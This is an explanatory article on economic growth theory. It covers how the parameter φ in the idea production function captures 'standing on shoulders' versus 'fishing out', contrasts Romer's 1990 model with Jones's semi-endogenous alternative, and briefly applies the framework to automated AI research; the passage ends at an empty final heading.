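# Standing on shoulders versus fishing out in models of economic growth

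## Ideas, research effort and the production of new knowledge

Past discoveries can help researchers make new ones, as calculus helped the physicists who came after Newton. Economists call this effect "standing on shoulders". The opposite effect, "fishing out", occurs when earlier researchers have made the easy discoveries and left the hard ones. Growth models combine the two effects in a single number, φ (phi), whose value determines whether incomes can keep rising steadily once the number of researchers stops rising. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for some 150 years, as Charles Jones notes in *Paul Romer* (2019), a review of Romer's Nobel-winning work. Economists who disagree about φ also disagree about what sustained that growth.

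### Why ideas are unlike other goods

Romer starts by distinguishing ideas from everything else. Most goods are rival, which means that one person's use of them leaves less for others. When a surgeon spends an hour on one patient, for example, nobody else can have that hour. An idea, meaning a design, a formula or a set of instructions, is nonrival because one person's use of it leaves just as much for the next person.

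One of Romer's favourite examples is oral rehydration therapy. Millions of children in developing countries used to die of diarrhoea, partly because their parents withheld fluids and the children dehydrated. A little sugar and a few cheap salts and minerals, dissolved in water in the right proportions, will rehydrate them. Each dose uses up some sugar and salt, but no dose uses up the recipe, and once doctors had it they could treat any number of children. (Nonrival does not mean free. A patent can stop people from using a formula, but that is a fact about the law. The formula itself would still serve everyone at once.)

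A company that wants to double its output of computer chips can build a second, identical factory with the same machines and equally skilled workers. Both factories can use the same chip design, because designs are nonrival. Doubling the rival inputs is therefore enough to double output, and a company that also improves the design will more than double it. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

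Giving a million office workers computers to make them more productive means building a million computers, but a spreadsheet program has to be written only once for all of them to use it. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on the number of ideas per head, so anything that enlarges the stock, such as more people looking for ideas, can raise everybody's income.

### Putting a number on technology

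Economists write the stock of knowledge as A. Because nobody can count ideas, they usually infer A for a whole economy from total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is an index of output divided by an index of combined inputs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) reports that the output of private businesses outside farming rose by 2.6 percent in 2025. Their capital input grew by 2.7 percent and their labour input by 1.1 percent, a combined rise of 1.7 percent using the Bureau's weights. TFP rose by the difference, 0.8 percent after rounding. This was an ordinary year, as annual TFP growth averaged 0.6 percent from 2007 to 2019 and 1.0 percent from 2019 to 2025.

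TFP is a residual, so it reflects more than new ideas. The notes to *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, the version of the series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, list efficiency improvements, returns to scale and the reallocation of resources alongside technological change. If workers move from badly run firms to well-run ones, TFP rises even though nobody has discovered anything. Individual technologies often have more direct measures, such as the number of transistors on a chip.

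### The idea production function

An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 percent. If a shop raises a price by 1 percent and sells 2 percent less, the elasticity of sales with respect to price is −2. In an equation built from powers, the elasticity is the exponent. When y = x^0.5, a 1 percent rise in x raises y by about half a percent, and doubling x multiplies y by 2^0.5, or about 1.41.

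The equation at the centre of the whole subject has two such exponents. Economists call it the idea production function, because it treats new knowledge as one more thing that labour can make:

Ȧ = δ·L^λ·A^φ

- A is the level of technology, or the stock of knowledge that researchers have built up so far.
- Ȧ ("A-dot") is the increase in A per unit of time: the amount of new knowledge that researchers add in a year, say.
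- L is research effort, either the number of researchers or research spending divided by researchers' wages, which converts a sum of money into the number of researchers it could hire.
- δ (delta) is a constant that sets the scale and depends on the units of the other quantities.
- λ (lambda) is the elasticity of new knowledge with respect to simultaneous research effort: the percentage by which Ȧ rises when L is 1 percent larger and A is the same.
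- φ is the elasticity of new knowledge with respect to the stock of knowledge: the percentage by which Ȧ changes when A is 1 percent larger and L is the same.

Unusually for a production function, A, the stock of knowledge, appears on both sides of the equation. Textbook models don't treat existing cars as an input to making new ones, but here existing knowledge affects the production of new knowledge. The parameter φ measures how much it helps (φ above 0) or hinders (φ below 0).

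The other exponent, λ, deals with crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much new knowledge in a given year. But two teams racing towards the same molecule may end up with one discovery between them. This effect is usually called "stepping on toes", and because of it Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, thinks it natural to suppose that λ is below 1. With λ at 0.75, doubling the number of researchers multiplies their yearly output by only 2^0.75, about 1.68. The mathematics also allows λ above 1, which would mean that researchers working at the same time help one another more than they hinder one another.

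Stepping on toes and fishing out are easy to confuse because both make an extra researcher look less useful. Stepping on toes depends on how many people are working at once, so halving the number of researchers would reduce it. That would not reduce fishing out, which depends on how much is already known, because the same thing cannot be discovered twice.

### The same equation with β

Many papers use a different form of the equation. Dividing both sides by A gives

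Ȧ/A = δ·L^λ·A^(φ−1) = δ·L^λ·A^(−β), where β = 1 − φ.

The left side is now the growth rate of technology, g, and β (beta) is the rate at which proportional improvements get harder as A rises. The two forms are equivalent, so β = 3 means φ = −2, and β = 0.2 means φ = 0.8. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), Jones says he goes back and forth between them in his own work. He likes β because it is normally positive and suits models in which an idea is a percentage improvement. The sign of φ, on the other hand, shows immediately whether past discoveries help or hurt new research.

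The choice of notation can mislead readers. Economists who use β usually describe a value above 0 as ideas "getting harder to find", which sounds like fishing out but is also compatible with standing on shoulders. If φ = 0.5, then β is also 0.5, and when A quadruples, the same researchers add twice as much new knowledge each year (4^0.5 = 2), so in this sense they are standing on shoulders. But the stock of knowledge is now four times as large, so its growth rate has halved, and the next 1 percent improvement takes twice the effort.

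Examples from particular fields show how proportional gains get harder. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which uses the β form for AI research, gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data scraped from the web, an easy improvement that developers could make only once.

### Research productivity

Economists rarely observe φ directly, but they can compute research productivity, the growth rate of technology divided by research effort. The best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, or steady growth of around 35 percent a year. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that keeping up this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Because the growth rate stayed the same while effort rose 18-fold, research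 productivity fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier level.

A fall of this kind does not by itself give a value for φ. Dividing the β form of the equation by L shows why:

research productivity = δ·L^(λ−1)·A^(−β)

The right side can shrink because A grows while β is above 0, or because L grows while λ is below 1. If λ is exactly 1, β accounts for the whole 18-fold fall in the chip example. If λ were 0.75, stepping on toes would account for a factor of about 2 (18^0.25 ≈ 2.06), and β would account for the remaining factor of nearly 9. Estimating φ therefore requires an assumption about λ or an estimate of it.

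### Slowing, exponential and hyperbolic growth

φ attracts so much attention because small differences in its value produce quite different futures. If research effort stays constant, δ·L^λ is a fixed number, k, and the idea production function reduces to Ȧ = k·A^φ. The table below uses k = 0.1 and starts A at 1, so technology initially grows at 10 percent a year whatever φ is. Each cell gives the level of technology, with its growth rate at that moment in brackets.

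| Year | φ = 0.5 (slowing) | φ = 1 (exponential) | φ = 1.5 (hyperbolic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 (10%) | 1.00 (10%) | 1.00 (10%) |
| 5 | 1.56 (8%) | 1.65 (10%) | 1.78 (13%) |
| 10 | 2.25 (6.7%) | 2.72 (10%) | 4.00 (20%) |
| 15 | 3.06 (5.7%) | 4.48 (10%) | 16.0 (40%) |
| 19 | 3.80 (5.1%) | 6.69 (10%) | 400 (200%) |
| 20 | 4.00 (5%) | 7.39 (10%) | no finite value |

When φ is 0.5, technology keeps improving, but its growth rate falls towards zero. Romer's model sets φ to 1, which gives a constant growth rate, with technology doubling about every seven years in this example. Jones's alternative sets φ below 1 and relies on growing research effort to sustain the growth rate.

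With φ at 1.5, growth is hyperbolic, meaning that A passes every finite level before a fixed date. The first doubling takes about 5.9 years, and each later one takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, so an endless series of doublings takes a total of only 20 years.

Such a model can be useful even if technology never reaches an infinite level. It may describe a stretch of rapid progress well and then fail when some limit begins to bind. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) warns against assuming that all accelerating growth is hyperbolic. A quantity that grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next, 30 percent the month after and so on eventually outgrows every exponential, yet it has a finite value on every date. Ord also points out that real feedback comes in rounds that take time. If no round can be shorter than, say, a month, only finitely many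 rounds fit into any finite period, so the infinite value in the last row of the table is out of reach however much each round achieves. The hyperbolic column is therefore best read as a description of shortening doubling times that holds only while the rounds can keep getting shorter.

### Two questions about φ

The first task is to estimate φ, which may well differ between chips, crops and the economy as a whole. The quality of the evidence also varies across the three.

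The equation holds φ constant as knowledge accumulates, because a power function has the same elasticity at every level of A. Jones chose that form in 2004 for simplicity. In his later review of Romer's work, he wrote that there is "no obvious reason" why the difficulty of finding ideas should change at a constant rate, and compared research to a diamond mine, where rich veins alternate with poor ones and the supply is ultimately finite. An estimate of φ from the past fifty years is a guide to the next fifty only if existing knowledge continues to affect research productivity in the same way.

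People who study AI care about the answers because AI systems have begun to do AI research. If better software supplies proportionally more research effort, then A raises L as well as Ȧ, and with λ at 1, a field whose φ is 0.5 moves from the slowing column of the table to the hyperbolic one. This prospect is close enough to matter. Chan, Winter and colleagues report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that, by the AI company Anthropic's own figures, the share of its research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

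## What the parameter φ measures

Suppose a field keeps the same number of researchers while its stock of knowledge, A, doubles. Under the idea production function, the amount of new knowledge they add each year changes by a factor of 2^φ. The growth rate of A is that amount divided by a stock now twice as large, so it changes by a factor of 2^φ/2, or 2^(φ−1). The table shows these factors for one value of φ in each range.

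| φ | β | New knowledge per year after A doubles | Growth rate after A doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | × 0.5 | × 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | × 1 | × 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 |
| 1 | 0 | × 2 | × 1 |
| 2 | −1 | × 4 | × 2 |

A larger stock of knowledge raises the amount that researchers add each year if φ is above 0. It also raises the growth rate of knowledge, but only if φ is above 1.

### An example for each range

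When φ is below 0, past discoveries make new ones harder to find. Jones compares this case to a pond that starts with only 100 fish, where each fish may be harder to catch than the last. The comparison is loose, because the pond is empty after 100 fish, whereas A^φ shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Crop breeding is a real example. Jones cites β values of around 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans, with crop yields as the measure of technology. A β of 7 means a φ of −6, so once corn yields have risen by 10 percent, the same research effort adds only 56 percent as many bushels per acre each year as before (1.1^−6 ≈ 0.56).

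At φ = 0, past knowledge on balance has no effect on how much new knowledge researchers produce. Similarly, a ship that keeps mapping the seabed with the same sonar covers the same area each year, however much earlier crews charted. The map grows by equal amounts, so its percentage growth keeps falling. Adding 10 units expands a map of 100 units by 10 percent, but a map of 1,000 units by only 1 percent.

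For computer chips, φ falls between 0 and 1. Jones puts β at about 0.2 for Moore's law, which makes φ about 0.8. Past work clearly helps, because engineers design each generation of chips with software that runs on earlier generations. With φ at 0.8, doubling the number of transistors on a chip lets the same research effort add 1.74 times as many transistors per year. That is less than double, so the growth rate still drops by 13 percent.

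φ equals 1 when knowledge helps in exact proportion to its size. Picture programmers who build new routines out of a shared library of old ones. If a library twice as large lets them write exactly twice as many new routines a year, the library grows at a constant percentage rate for as long as the team stays the same size.

φ could be above 1 if new ideas came from combining pairs of old ones. A chemist who knows 10 compounds can try 45 pairs, and one who knows 20 can try 190. If the number of useful discoveries per year rose in proportion to the number of pairs, φ would be about 2.

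Twenty steps in a manufacturing process can be ordered in so many ways that, as Jones notes, someone who had tried one order every second since the universe began would have tried less than a fifth of them. But most combinations are useless. Jones repeats a reply that the economist George Akerlof is said to have made to a calculation of this kind: "Yes, but how many of them are like chicken ice cream?" A chemist also has limited time for testing, so more candidates push φ above 1 only if researchers can pick out the good ones without trying most of the bad ones.

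### Harder to find, and still standing on shoulders

When φ lies between 0 and 1, growing knowledge lets the same researchers add more each year, but each percentage gain takes more work. Moore's law shows how much these two measures of productivity can differ. A doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014, the period that Bloom and colleagues cover, multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about 3 million. With a steady growth rate, the number of transistors that engineers add per year rises by the same factor. Research effort rose 18-fold over the period, so each doubling took 18 times as much research, but a researcher in 2014 still added, on average, about 165,000 times as many transistors per chip as a researcher in 1971.

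Jones puts the aggregate β for the US economy at roughly 3 if λ is 1, which makes φ about −2. Raising productivity by 1 percent therefore takes more research than it used to, and so does raising it by one fixed unit.

What φ measures depends on what counts as one idea. Bloom and colleagues follow several earlier models and define ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant exponential growth. One idea then raises incomes by a certain percentage on average, not by a certain number of dollars. In the 2017 draft of their paper, they call this "just a convenient definition" and concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title.

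In *Should-Read*, a short notice of that draft, a commentator for the Washington research centre Equitable Growth objected to the definition. The commentator argued that ideas are getting harder to find only under the specification the four economists adopted, and asked why that should be the benchmark. The objection to the wording is fair. But growth theorists are trying to explain why incomes have grown by a steady percentage for so long, and a constant dollar increase each year would not produce that. If the aim is to explain percentage growth, φ = 1 is the border that matters.

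### Two opposite forces in one number

Jones describes φ as the net effect of standing on shoulders and fishing out. Suppose that past knowledge, A, multiplies researchers' output by A^s because it supplies tools and methods, and by A^(−f) because the easy discoveries have already been made. The combined effect is A^(s−f), so φ = s − f. Economists can estimate only this difference from data on technology and research effort, not s and f separately.

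φ is therefore 0 in the seabed survey, where neither force operates, and also in a field where s and f are both 2. Similarly, a φ of −2.1 could mean that s = 0 and f = 2.1, so researchers get no help from their predecessors, or that s = 1 and f = 3.1, so they get some. If a fire destroyed every library and database in the second field, researchers would lose that help, but the easy discoveries would still not count as new, so they would produce less new knowledge even though φ is negative.

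φ can be negative even if good ideas are not running out. The economist Benjamin Jones documented in 2009 that inventors were older when they first patented and that research teams had grown. He argued, as Bloom and colleagues recount, that researchers have to learn more and more before they can push the frontier forward. On this account, good ideas could be as plentiful as ever but take more years of study to reach. An estimate of φ cannot distinguish this from fishing out. Better teaching might help researchers reach the frontier, but it would not replace ideas that had been fished out.

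### Why the sign of φ depends on the unit

The value of φ depends on which measure of technology economists choose.

Some choices about how to measure A do not affect β. If engineers count transistors in thousands instead of single units, every value of A shrinks by the same factor. Growth rates and β stay the same, and the constant δ changes to compensate.

Two measures of the same thing can differ by a power. An engineer can count all the transistors on a square chip or only those along one edge, and the first count is the square of the second. A chip with 100 transistors along each edge has 10,000 in all, and doubling the edge count quadruples the total.

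In general, let B = A^k be a second measure of the same technology, with k above 0. A 1 percent rise in A raises B by about k percent, so the growth rate of B is k times the growth rate of A:

Ḃ/B = k·Ȧ/A = kδ·L^λ·A^(−β)

Because A = B^(1/k), the last term A^(−β) equals B^(−β/k). Substituting this gives

Ḃ/B = kδ·L^λ·B^(−β/k)

This equation for B has the same form as the idea production function. λ is unchanged, the constant is kδ, and β becomes β/k, so φ for B is 1 − β/k. In the chip example, k is 1/2 when we switch from the total to the edge count, so a β of 0.2 becomes 0.4 and a φ of 0.8 becomes 0.6.

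Changing the measure of technology can change φ enough to reverse its sign. Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 3.1 for the US economy, with TFP as the measure of technology, so φ is −2.1. The same history can also be described with B = A^5, where A is TFP. The table shows what happens under each measure when TFP doubles and research effort stays the same.

| | A = TFP | B = TFP^5 |
|---|---|---|
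| β | 3.1 | 0.62 |
| φ | −2.1 | 0.38 |
| Level of technology | × 2 | × 32 |
| New knowledge per year | × 0.23 | × 3.7 |
| Growth rate | × 0.12 | × 0.12 |

Measured by A, the researchers are fishing out, because they add less than a quarter as much each year as they used to, while measured by B they are standing on shoulders, because they add nearly four times as much. The researchers and their discoveries are the same in both columns, and the growth rate falls by the same proportion.

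The fifth power of TFP might come closer to counting ideas than TFP itself does. In the simple model in Jones's 2004 chapter, output per person is proportional to A^σ, where A is the stock of ideas and σ (sigma) determines how much output rises with it. If σ were 0.2, a value used here only as an illustration, doubling the number of ideas would raise output per person by about 15 percent, and the number of ideas would be proportional to the fifth power of productivity. Economists do not observe σ directly, but with a β of 3.1 for TFP, any σ below about 0.32 gives a φ above 0 for the stock of ideas.

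Patent counts give some idea of how much the choice of units matters in practice. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) tabulates earlier estimates of the idea production function, including those Michael Porter and Scott Stern made in 2000 from the patents of rich countries. Their most direct approach gave a φ between 0.84 and 1.19, far above the −2.1 estimated from TFP, though another of their specifications gave values as low as 0.02. Units may explain only part of the gap, because patents and TFP also differ in other ways. For example, a patent may be worthless. Still, the two sets of estimates are not rival measurements of one quantity.

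Economists also make a milder change of unit as a matter of routine. TFP multiplies the whole of output:

Y = A·K^α·N^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital, N is the number of workers and α (alpha) is the weight on capital, usually about one-third. Growth models often attach technology to labour alone instead, as Jones does in his accounting of US growth:

Y = K^α·(Z·N)^(1−α)

Z is labour-augmenting technology, which has the same effect on output as extra workers. The two equations agree when A = Z^(1−α), so Z equals A^(1/(1−α)), or A^1.5 if α is one-third. Jones's figure of around 1.3 percent a year for US TFP growth since 1950 is in labour-augmenting units and corresponds to about 0.9 percent in conventional ones. Converting from conventional to labour-augmenting units lowers a β of 3.1 to about 2.1 and raises φ from −2.1 to −1.1, which still implies fishing out. In a field with a conventional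 β of 1.2, the same conversion would raise φ from −0.2 to 0.2, which implies standing on shoulders.

The choice of unit does not affect whether φ is below, equal to, or above 1, because dividing β by a positive k cannot change its sign. It can affect whether φ is above or below 0. The φ for B is positive whenever k is larger than β, so for any technology with φ below 1, some choices of k put φ above 0 and others put it below. Whether φ indicates "standing on shoulders" or "fishing out" therefore depends on both the technology and how it is measured.

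Even the border at φ = 1 holds only among measures of technology that are powers of one another. Suppose φ is 1, so that constant research effort makes A grow exponentially. If we instead measure technology by the logarithm of A, the measure rises by the same amount each year, so its φ is 0. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of estimation methods, gives a rule for cases where it may be unclear whether a series X, its logarithm or its exponential should be A. Under this rule, researchers should pick the version for which exponential growth in research inputs eventually leads to exponential growth in A.

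Karthik Tadepalli of the research institute GovAI makes the corresponding point about AI in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He writes that the level of AI technology "has no natural units", so data can determine β and similar elasticities only up to a common scale, though their ratios don't depend on that scale. Studies of AI research therefore usually use software efficiency as the unit, since it translates directly into the amount of research that AI systems can do.

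### Telling φ apart from λ and δ

φ, λ and δ all affect how much a group of researchers discovers, but they answer to different changes in circumstances. Take a field of medical research in which λ is 1, φ is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, and choose units so that research effort and the stock of knowledge both start at 1. The first row of the table shows how much new knowledge the field produces in a year at the start, with twice as many researchers, and with twice as much knowledge. Each of the other rows changes one parameter and leaves the rest alone.

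| | At the start | Twice the researchers | Twice the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original field | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| λ falls to 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| φ falls to −0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| δ doubles to 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

λ might fall because laboratories started to keep their plans secret and so duplicated more of one another's work. A given team would still benefit from earlier discoveries just as much as before.

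φ might fall because the remaining diseases turned out to have more complicated causes than the ones that researchers had already dealt with. Hiring would work as well as ever, but each advance would leave a harder problem behind it.

δ might double because physicists invented a much better microscope and every laboratory bought one. Output would be twice as high at every size of the field and at every stage of its progress. If medical researchers had built the microscope on the strength of their own earlier discoveries, however, its effect would belong in φ, because it would be a way in which the field's past work helped its present work. The distinction is clear in theory but hard to draw in data. When outside fields keep supplying better tools while A rises, an estimate that leaves the tools out will credit some of their effect to φ.

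λ is the harder one to separate, because research effort and technology have usually risen together. When A grows at a steady rate g and research effort at a steady rate n, the two parameters have to satisfy β = λ·n/g, and many pairs of values do. Bloom and colleagues settle on λ = 1 as their benchmark. One of their reasons is that they measure effort by research spending divided by wages, so less talented recruits, who earn less, already count for less. Another is that duplication may be severe when a field doubles its staff within a year and much milder when it does so over decades. They also point out that economists have no agreed value for λ, and that at least one has considered values above 1. With λ at 0.75 instead, the aggregate β of 3.1 would come down to about 2.3, and φ would rise from −2.1 to about −1.3.

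## Romer's model and Jones's alternative

Romer's 1990 model and Jones's 1995 alternative describe nearly the same economy, with the same kinds of firms, patents and researchers, but they use different values of φ. As a result, doubling research effort raises a country's growth rate permanently in Romer's model but only temporarily in Jones's.

### Romer's research equation

In the standard growth model of the time, published by Robert Solow in 1956, technology improved at a rate set outside the model. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer 1989), the working paper that became the 1990 article, described an economy in which people improve technology because they profit from it. Researchers produce designs for new kinds of machines. A firm buys a design and recovers its price by renting out the machines for more than they cost to make. Other firms use workers and these machines to produce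 everything else. The stock of knowledge, A, is the number of designs.

A design is useful in two ways. Its owner can make a new machine from it, and a patent can stop anyone else from doing so. Other researchers can also learn from it, and a patent can't prevent that. In Romer's example, an inventor patents a widget, so nobody else may sell widgets, but a rival is free to study the patent and pick up something that helps in designing a "wodget". For this reason every researcher works with the whole stock of designs, and the research equation is

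Ȧ = δ·L·A

For Romer, L is the amount of human capital (education and training) that people devote to research. This is the idea production function with λ and φ both equal to 1. Dividing by A gives

g = δ·L

In Romer's model, if 1,000 researchers can make technology grow by 2 percent a year, the same number can sustain that rate indefinitely, because each researcher's output rises in proportion to the stock of designs. Romer compares two engineers with the same years of education, one working today and the other a century ago. Today's engineer is more productive because she can draw on a hundred more years of solved design problems.

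Setting φ to 1 also keeps people in research. In Romer's model, manufacturing wages rise in proportion to A because workers have more kinds of machines to use. If A raised researchers' output less than proportionally, manufacturers would gradually outbid laboratories for skilled workers, and growth would slow for that reason too.

### The scale effect

Since g = δ·L, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate permanently. Economists call this the scale effect. If two isolated countries each have 1,000 researchers and grow by 2 percent a year, both will grow by 4 percent after they pool their knowledge, provided that their researchers don't duplicate one another's work.

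Romer concluded from this that trade with the rest of the world could raise even a very large country's growth rate, and that the effect depended on the human capital of its trading partners, not their population. In his model, a government could raise long-run growth by subsidising research, but a subsidy for ordinary machinery would have no lasting effect on growth. A country with too little human capital might not grow at all.

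As evidence, Romer cited the economic historian Kenneth Sokoloff's work on patents in the early nineteenth-century United States. When a new canal or a dredged river opened a county to water transport, patenting there rose sharply. This supports the idea that people do more research when they can sell to a larger market. It doesn't show that more research makes technology grow permanently faster, a claim that requires φ to be 1.

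### How Romer defended the assumption

Romer considered it a substantive assumption that more research effort produces more designs, and another that a larger stock of designs makes researchers more productive. Together these mean that λ and φ are both positive. He set each to exactly 1 to keep the mathematics simple, and in the 1989 version he described this choice as one of "analytical convenience".

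Romer was more explicit in 1990. He wrote that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model", because it came from making Ȧ proportional to A. He said that whether research opportunities were running out was an empirical question that this kind of theory could not answer. Besides convenience, he gave two reasons for his choice. He knew of no evidence from recent history that opportunities were shrinking, and he thought that assumptions about a distant future with vastly more knowledge mattered little for explaining how other things in the model affect growth.

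There is a separate dispute over whether φ = 1 is too special a value to build a theory on. Jones began with Romer's first reason and looked at recent history.

### More researchers, the same growth

Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, started from how steady American growth had been. An economist in 1929 who fitted a straight trend line to the logarithm of US income per person since 1880 and extended it to 1987 would have overestimated income in 1987 by only about 5 percent. So if something that permanently raises growth had increased a great deal over that century, something else must have offset it.

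The number of scientists and engineers in research and development rose from fewer than 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s in the United States, and from about 120,000 in 1965 to more than 400,000 in 1987 in Japan. Over the same decades, TFP growth showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany and a downward trend in France and Japan. If g = δ·L held and US technology had grown by 2 percent a year in 1950, a fivefold rise in L would have raised that rate to 10 percent.

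Jones acknowledged that his growth data were noisy. Average US growth in 1950–1987 was within a tenth of a percentage point of the 1880–1929 average, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from −1.69 to +1.88 points. Growth could therefore have almost doubled without his test detecting it, but a jump of 8 points would fall far outside that interval.

A defender of Romer's equation could reply that ideas cross borders, so counting one country's researchers is a mistake. Jones noted that the number of researchers had risen strongly in all four countries, so adding them together would not help. A defender could also reply that δ fell just fast enough to cancel the rise in L. Jones called this kind of repair "intellectually unpleasant", since nothing in the model explains why δ should fall.

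The counts of researchers are also imperfect. Jones (2002) points out in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* that the official American definition covers science and engineering work that requires the equivalent of a four-year degree, so it probably left out the young Steve Jobs and Bill Gates. Research has also become more formal over time, and some of the measured increase may be work that people were already doing under another name. But even if half of the measured increase in the United States came from such relabeling, Romer's equation would still predict that growth had more than doubled.

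In their account of Jones's test, Abdih and Joutz (2006) stress that the failed prediction depends on the assumption that existing knowledge strongly boosts new research. Jones changed this assumption by letting φ be less than 1, but kept Romer's firms, patents and profit-seeking inventors.

### The growth formula

Jones's second paper of that year, *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, works out the new version in full. Jones writes in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, a list of his articles with abstracts, that research by firms still generates growth, but the long-run rate depends only on parameters that economists usually take as given, including population growth.

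The derivation takes a few lines. Start with the β form of the idea production function:

g = δ·L^λ·A^(−β)

Let research effort grow at a constant rate n. Then L^λ grows at the rate λn, and A^(−β) shrinks at the rate βg. The growth rate of g is the sum of the two:

ġ/g = λn − βg

On a balanced growth path, where every quantity grows at a constant rate, g does not change, so the left side is zero. This gives

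g = λn/β = λn/(1 − φ)

When β is positive, the economy moves towards the growth rate λn/β by itself. If technology is growing faster than this, βg is larger than λn and growth slows down. If technology is growing more slowly, growth speeds up.

Romer's case is β = 0, where the term βg disappears and ġ/g = λn. Growth is then constant only if research effort is constant. If λ = 1 and the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year, the growth rate of technology also rises by 1 percent a year (from 2 percent to 2.02 percent in the first year), without limit. Romer avoided this by assuming a fixed population.

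Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the US economy, a β of 3.1 with λ = 1, shows what the formula implies:

- If research effort grows by 4 percent a year, technology grows by 4/3.1, or about 1.3 percent.
- If research effort grows by 1 percent a year, technology grows by about 0.3 percent.
- If research effort stays constant, growth fades towards zero.

These are growth rates of TFP. Income per person grows about one and a half times as fast, because better technology also makes it worthwhile to invest in more capital. TFP growth of 1.3 percent therefore corresponds to income growth of about 1.9 percent, close to the historical American rate.

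The share of people who do research can rise for a long time, but it can't pass 100 percent, so in the very long run n can't exceed the population growth rate. Economists call this kind of growth semi-endogenous because it comes from research that people choose to do, but its long-run rate depends on how fast the number of researchers can grow. They call growth in Romer's model fully endogenous because a constant research effort sustains it.

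In Jones's model, falling research productivity need not drive people out of research, as it would in Romer's model, where the population is fixed. Population growth enlarges the market for each new machine, which raises the price of designs enough to offset the growing effort each design takes.

### Level effects and growth effects

Suppose a government doubles the number of researchers once, and research effort then keeps growing at its old rate. Rearranging the β form gives A^β = δ·L^λ/g. In the long run g returns to its old value, so A ends up 2^(λ/β) times as high as it would otherwise have been. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, this is 2^0.32, or about 1.25.

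Technology therefore ends up permanently 25 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. Economists call this a level effect. A growth effect is a permanent change in the growth rate, which creates a gap that keeps widening.

The table compares how the two models respond to a doubling of research effort. In both, technology grows by 1.3 percent a year before the doubling. Apart from the doubling, research effort is constant in Romer's model and grows by 4 percent a year in Jones's. "Gain" is how far technology has risen above the path it would have followed without the doubling.

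| Years after the doubling | Jones: growth rate | Jones: gain | Romer: growth rate | Romer: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% | 0% | 2.6% | 0% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 10% | 2.6% | 14% |
| 25 | 1.6% | 17% | 2.6% | 38% |
| 50 | 1.4% | 22% | 2.6% | 91% |
| 100 | 1.3% | 25% | 2.6% | 263% |

For the first ten years, it would be hard to tell from the data which model was right. This partly supports Romer's claim that the exact form of the equation mattered little for his purposes. But the models' gains are far apart by year 50, and his conclusion that a research subsidy raises growth permanently holds only in his own model.

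A level effect can still be worth a lot of money. Once capital has adjusted, a permanent 25 percent increase in TFP leaves income per person about 40 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. A government that believed Jones's model could still have good reason to subsidise research, but it shouldn't expect the subsidy to change the long-run growth rate.

### How much past growth was temporary

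If long-run growth depends on population, steady American growth needs another explanation, because the population of the advanced economies has grown much more slowly than their research effort. In his 2002 paper, Jones argued that American growth had come from a long series of level effects. Each rise in the share of people doing research, or in years of schooling, temporarily speeds up income growth. If these rises continue at a steady pace, growth looks constant. Jones called this a constant growth path, which, unlike a balanced growth path, cannot continue forever.

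Jones then divided the growth of US output per hour between 1950 and 1993, which averaged 2.0 percent a year, among its sources. He assumed that all countries share ideas and that France, West Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States produce the new ones. The number of researchers in these five countries grew by 4.8 percent a year. Only 1.2 points of that came from growth in total employment, and the rest came from a more than fourfold rise in research intensity, the share of workers who do research. The average schooling of American adults rose from about 8.5 years to 12.5, and he assumed, in line with studies of wages, that each extra year makes a worker about 7 percent more productive.

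| Source of growth, 1950–1993 | Percentage points a year | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Rising research intensity | 0.97 | 49% |
| Rising educational attainment | 0.63 | 32% |
| Growing employment in the five countries | 0.32 | 16% |
| Capital and the reallocation of labour | 0.08 | 3% |

Only the contribution in the third row can last, and only while employment grows. On these figures, output per hour grows about 0.3 percent a year in the long run, roughly 15 percent of the past US rate.

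This exercise does not test Jones's model, because he assumed that φ is below 1 and chose the ratio λ/(1 − φ) to make the parts add up to observed growth. The resulting ratio was 0.27, with technology in labour-augmenting units. Separate statistical estimates gave him a range of 0.05 to 0.33, which would put the lasting part of growth at between 3 and 20 percent of the total. The exact shares are uncertain, but within that range most of the growth since 1950 came from changes that can't go on for ever. In 2014, Jones and John Fernald concluded that such changes might account for up to 75 percent of growth over the previous fifty years.

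The slowdown may not come soon. Less than 1 percent of workers did measured research in 1993, so that share had a great deal of room to rise. Jones calculated that if research intensity stopped rising, productivity growth would take about 26 years to halve in a middling case, with λ at one-half, a ratio of 0.2 and population growth of 1 percent. Other plausible values gave estimates from 3 to 82 years.

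Jones also described a case in which growth outlasted one of its sources. Much of American growth in the nineteenth century came from a rising rate of investment in physical capital, which could not continue indefinitely either. When the rate stopped rising, growth did not fall, because education and research took its place. Another source might replace them in turn, though the model gives no reason to count on it.

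### If the number of researchers stops growing

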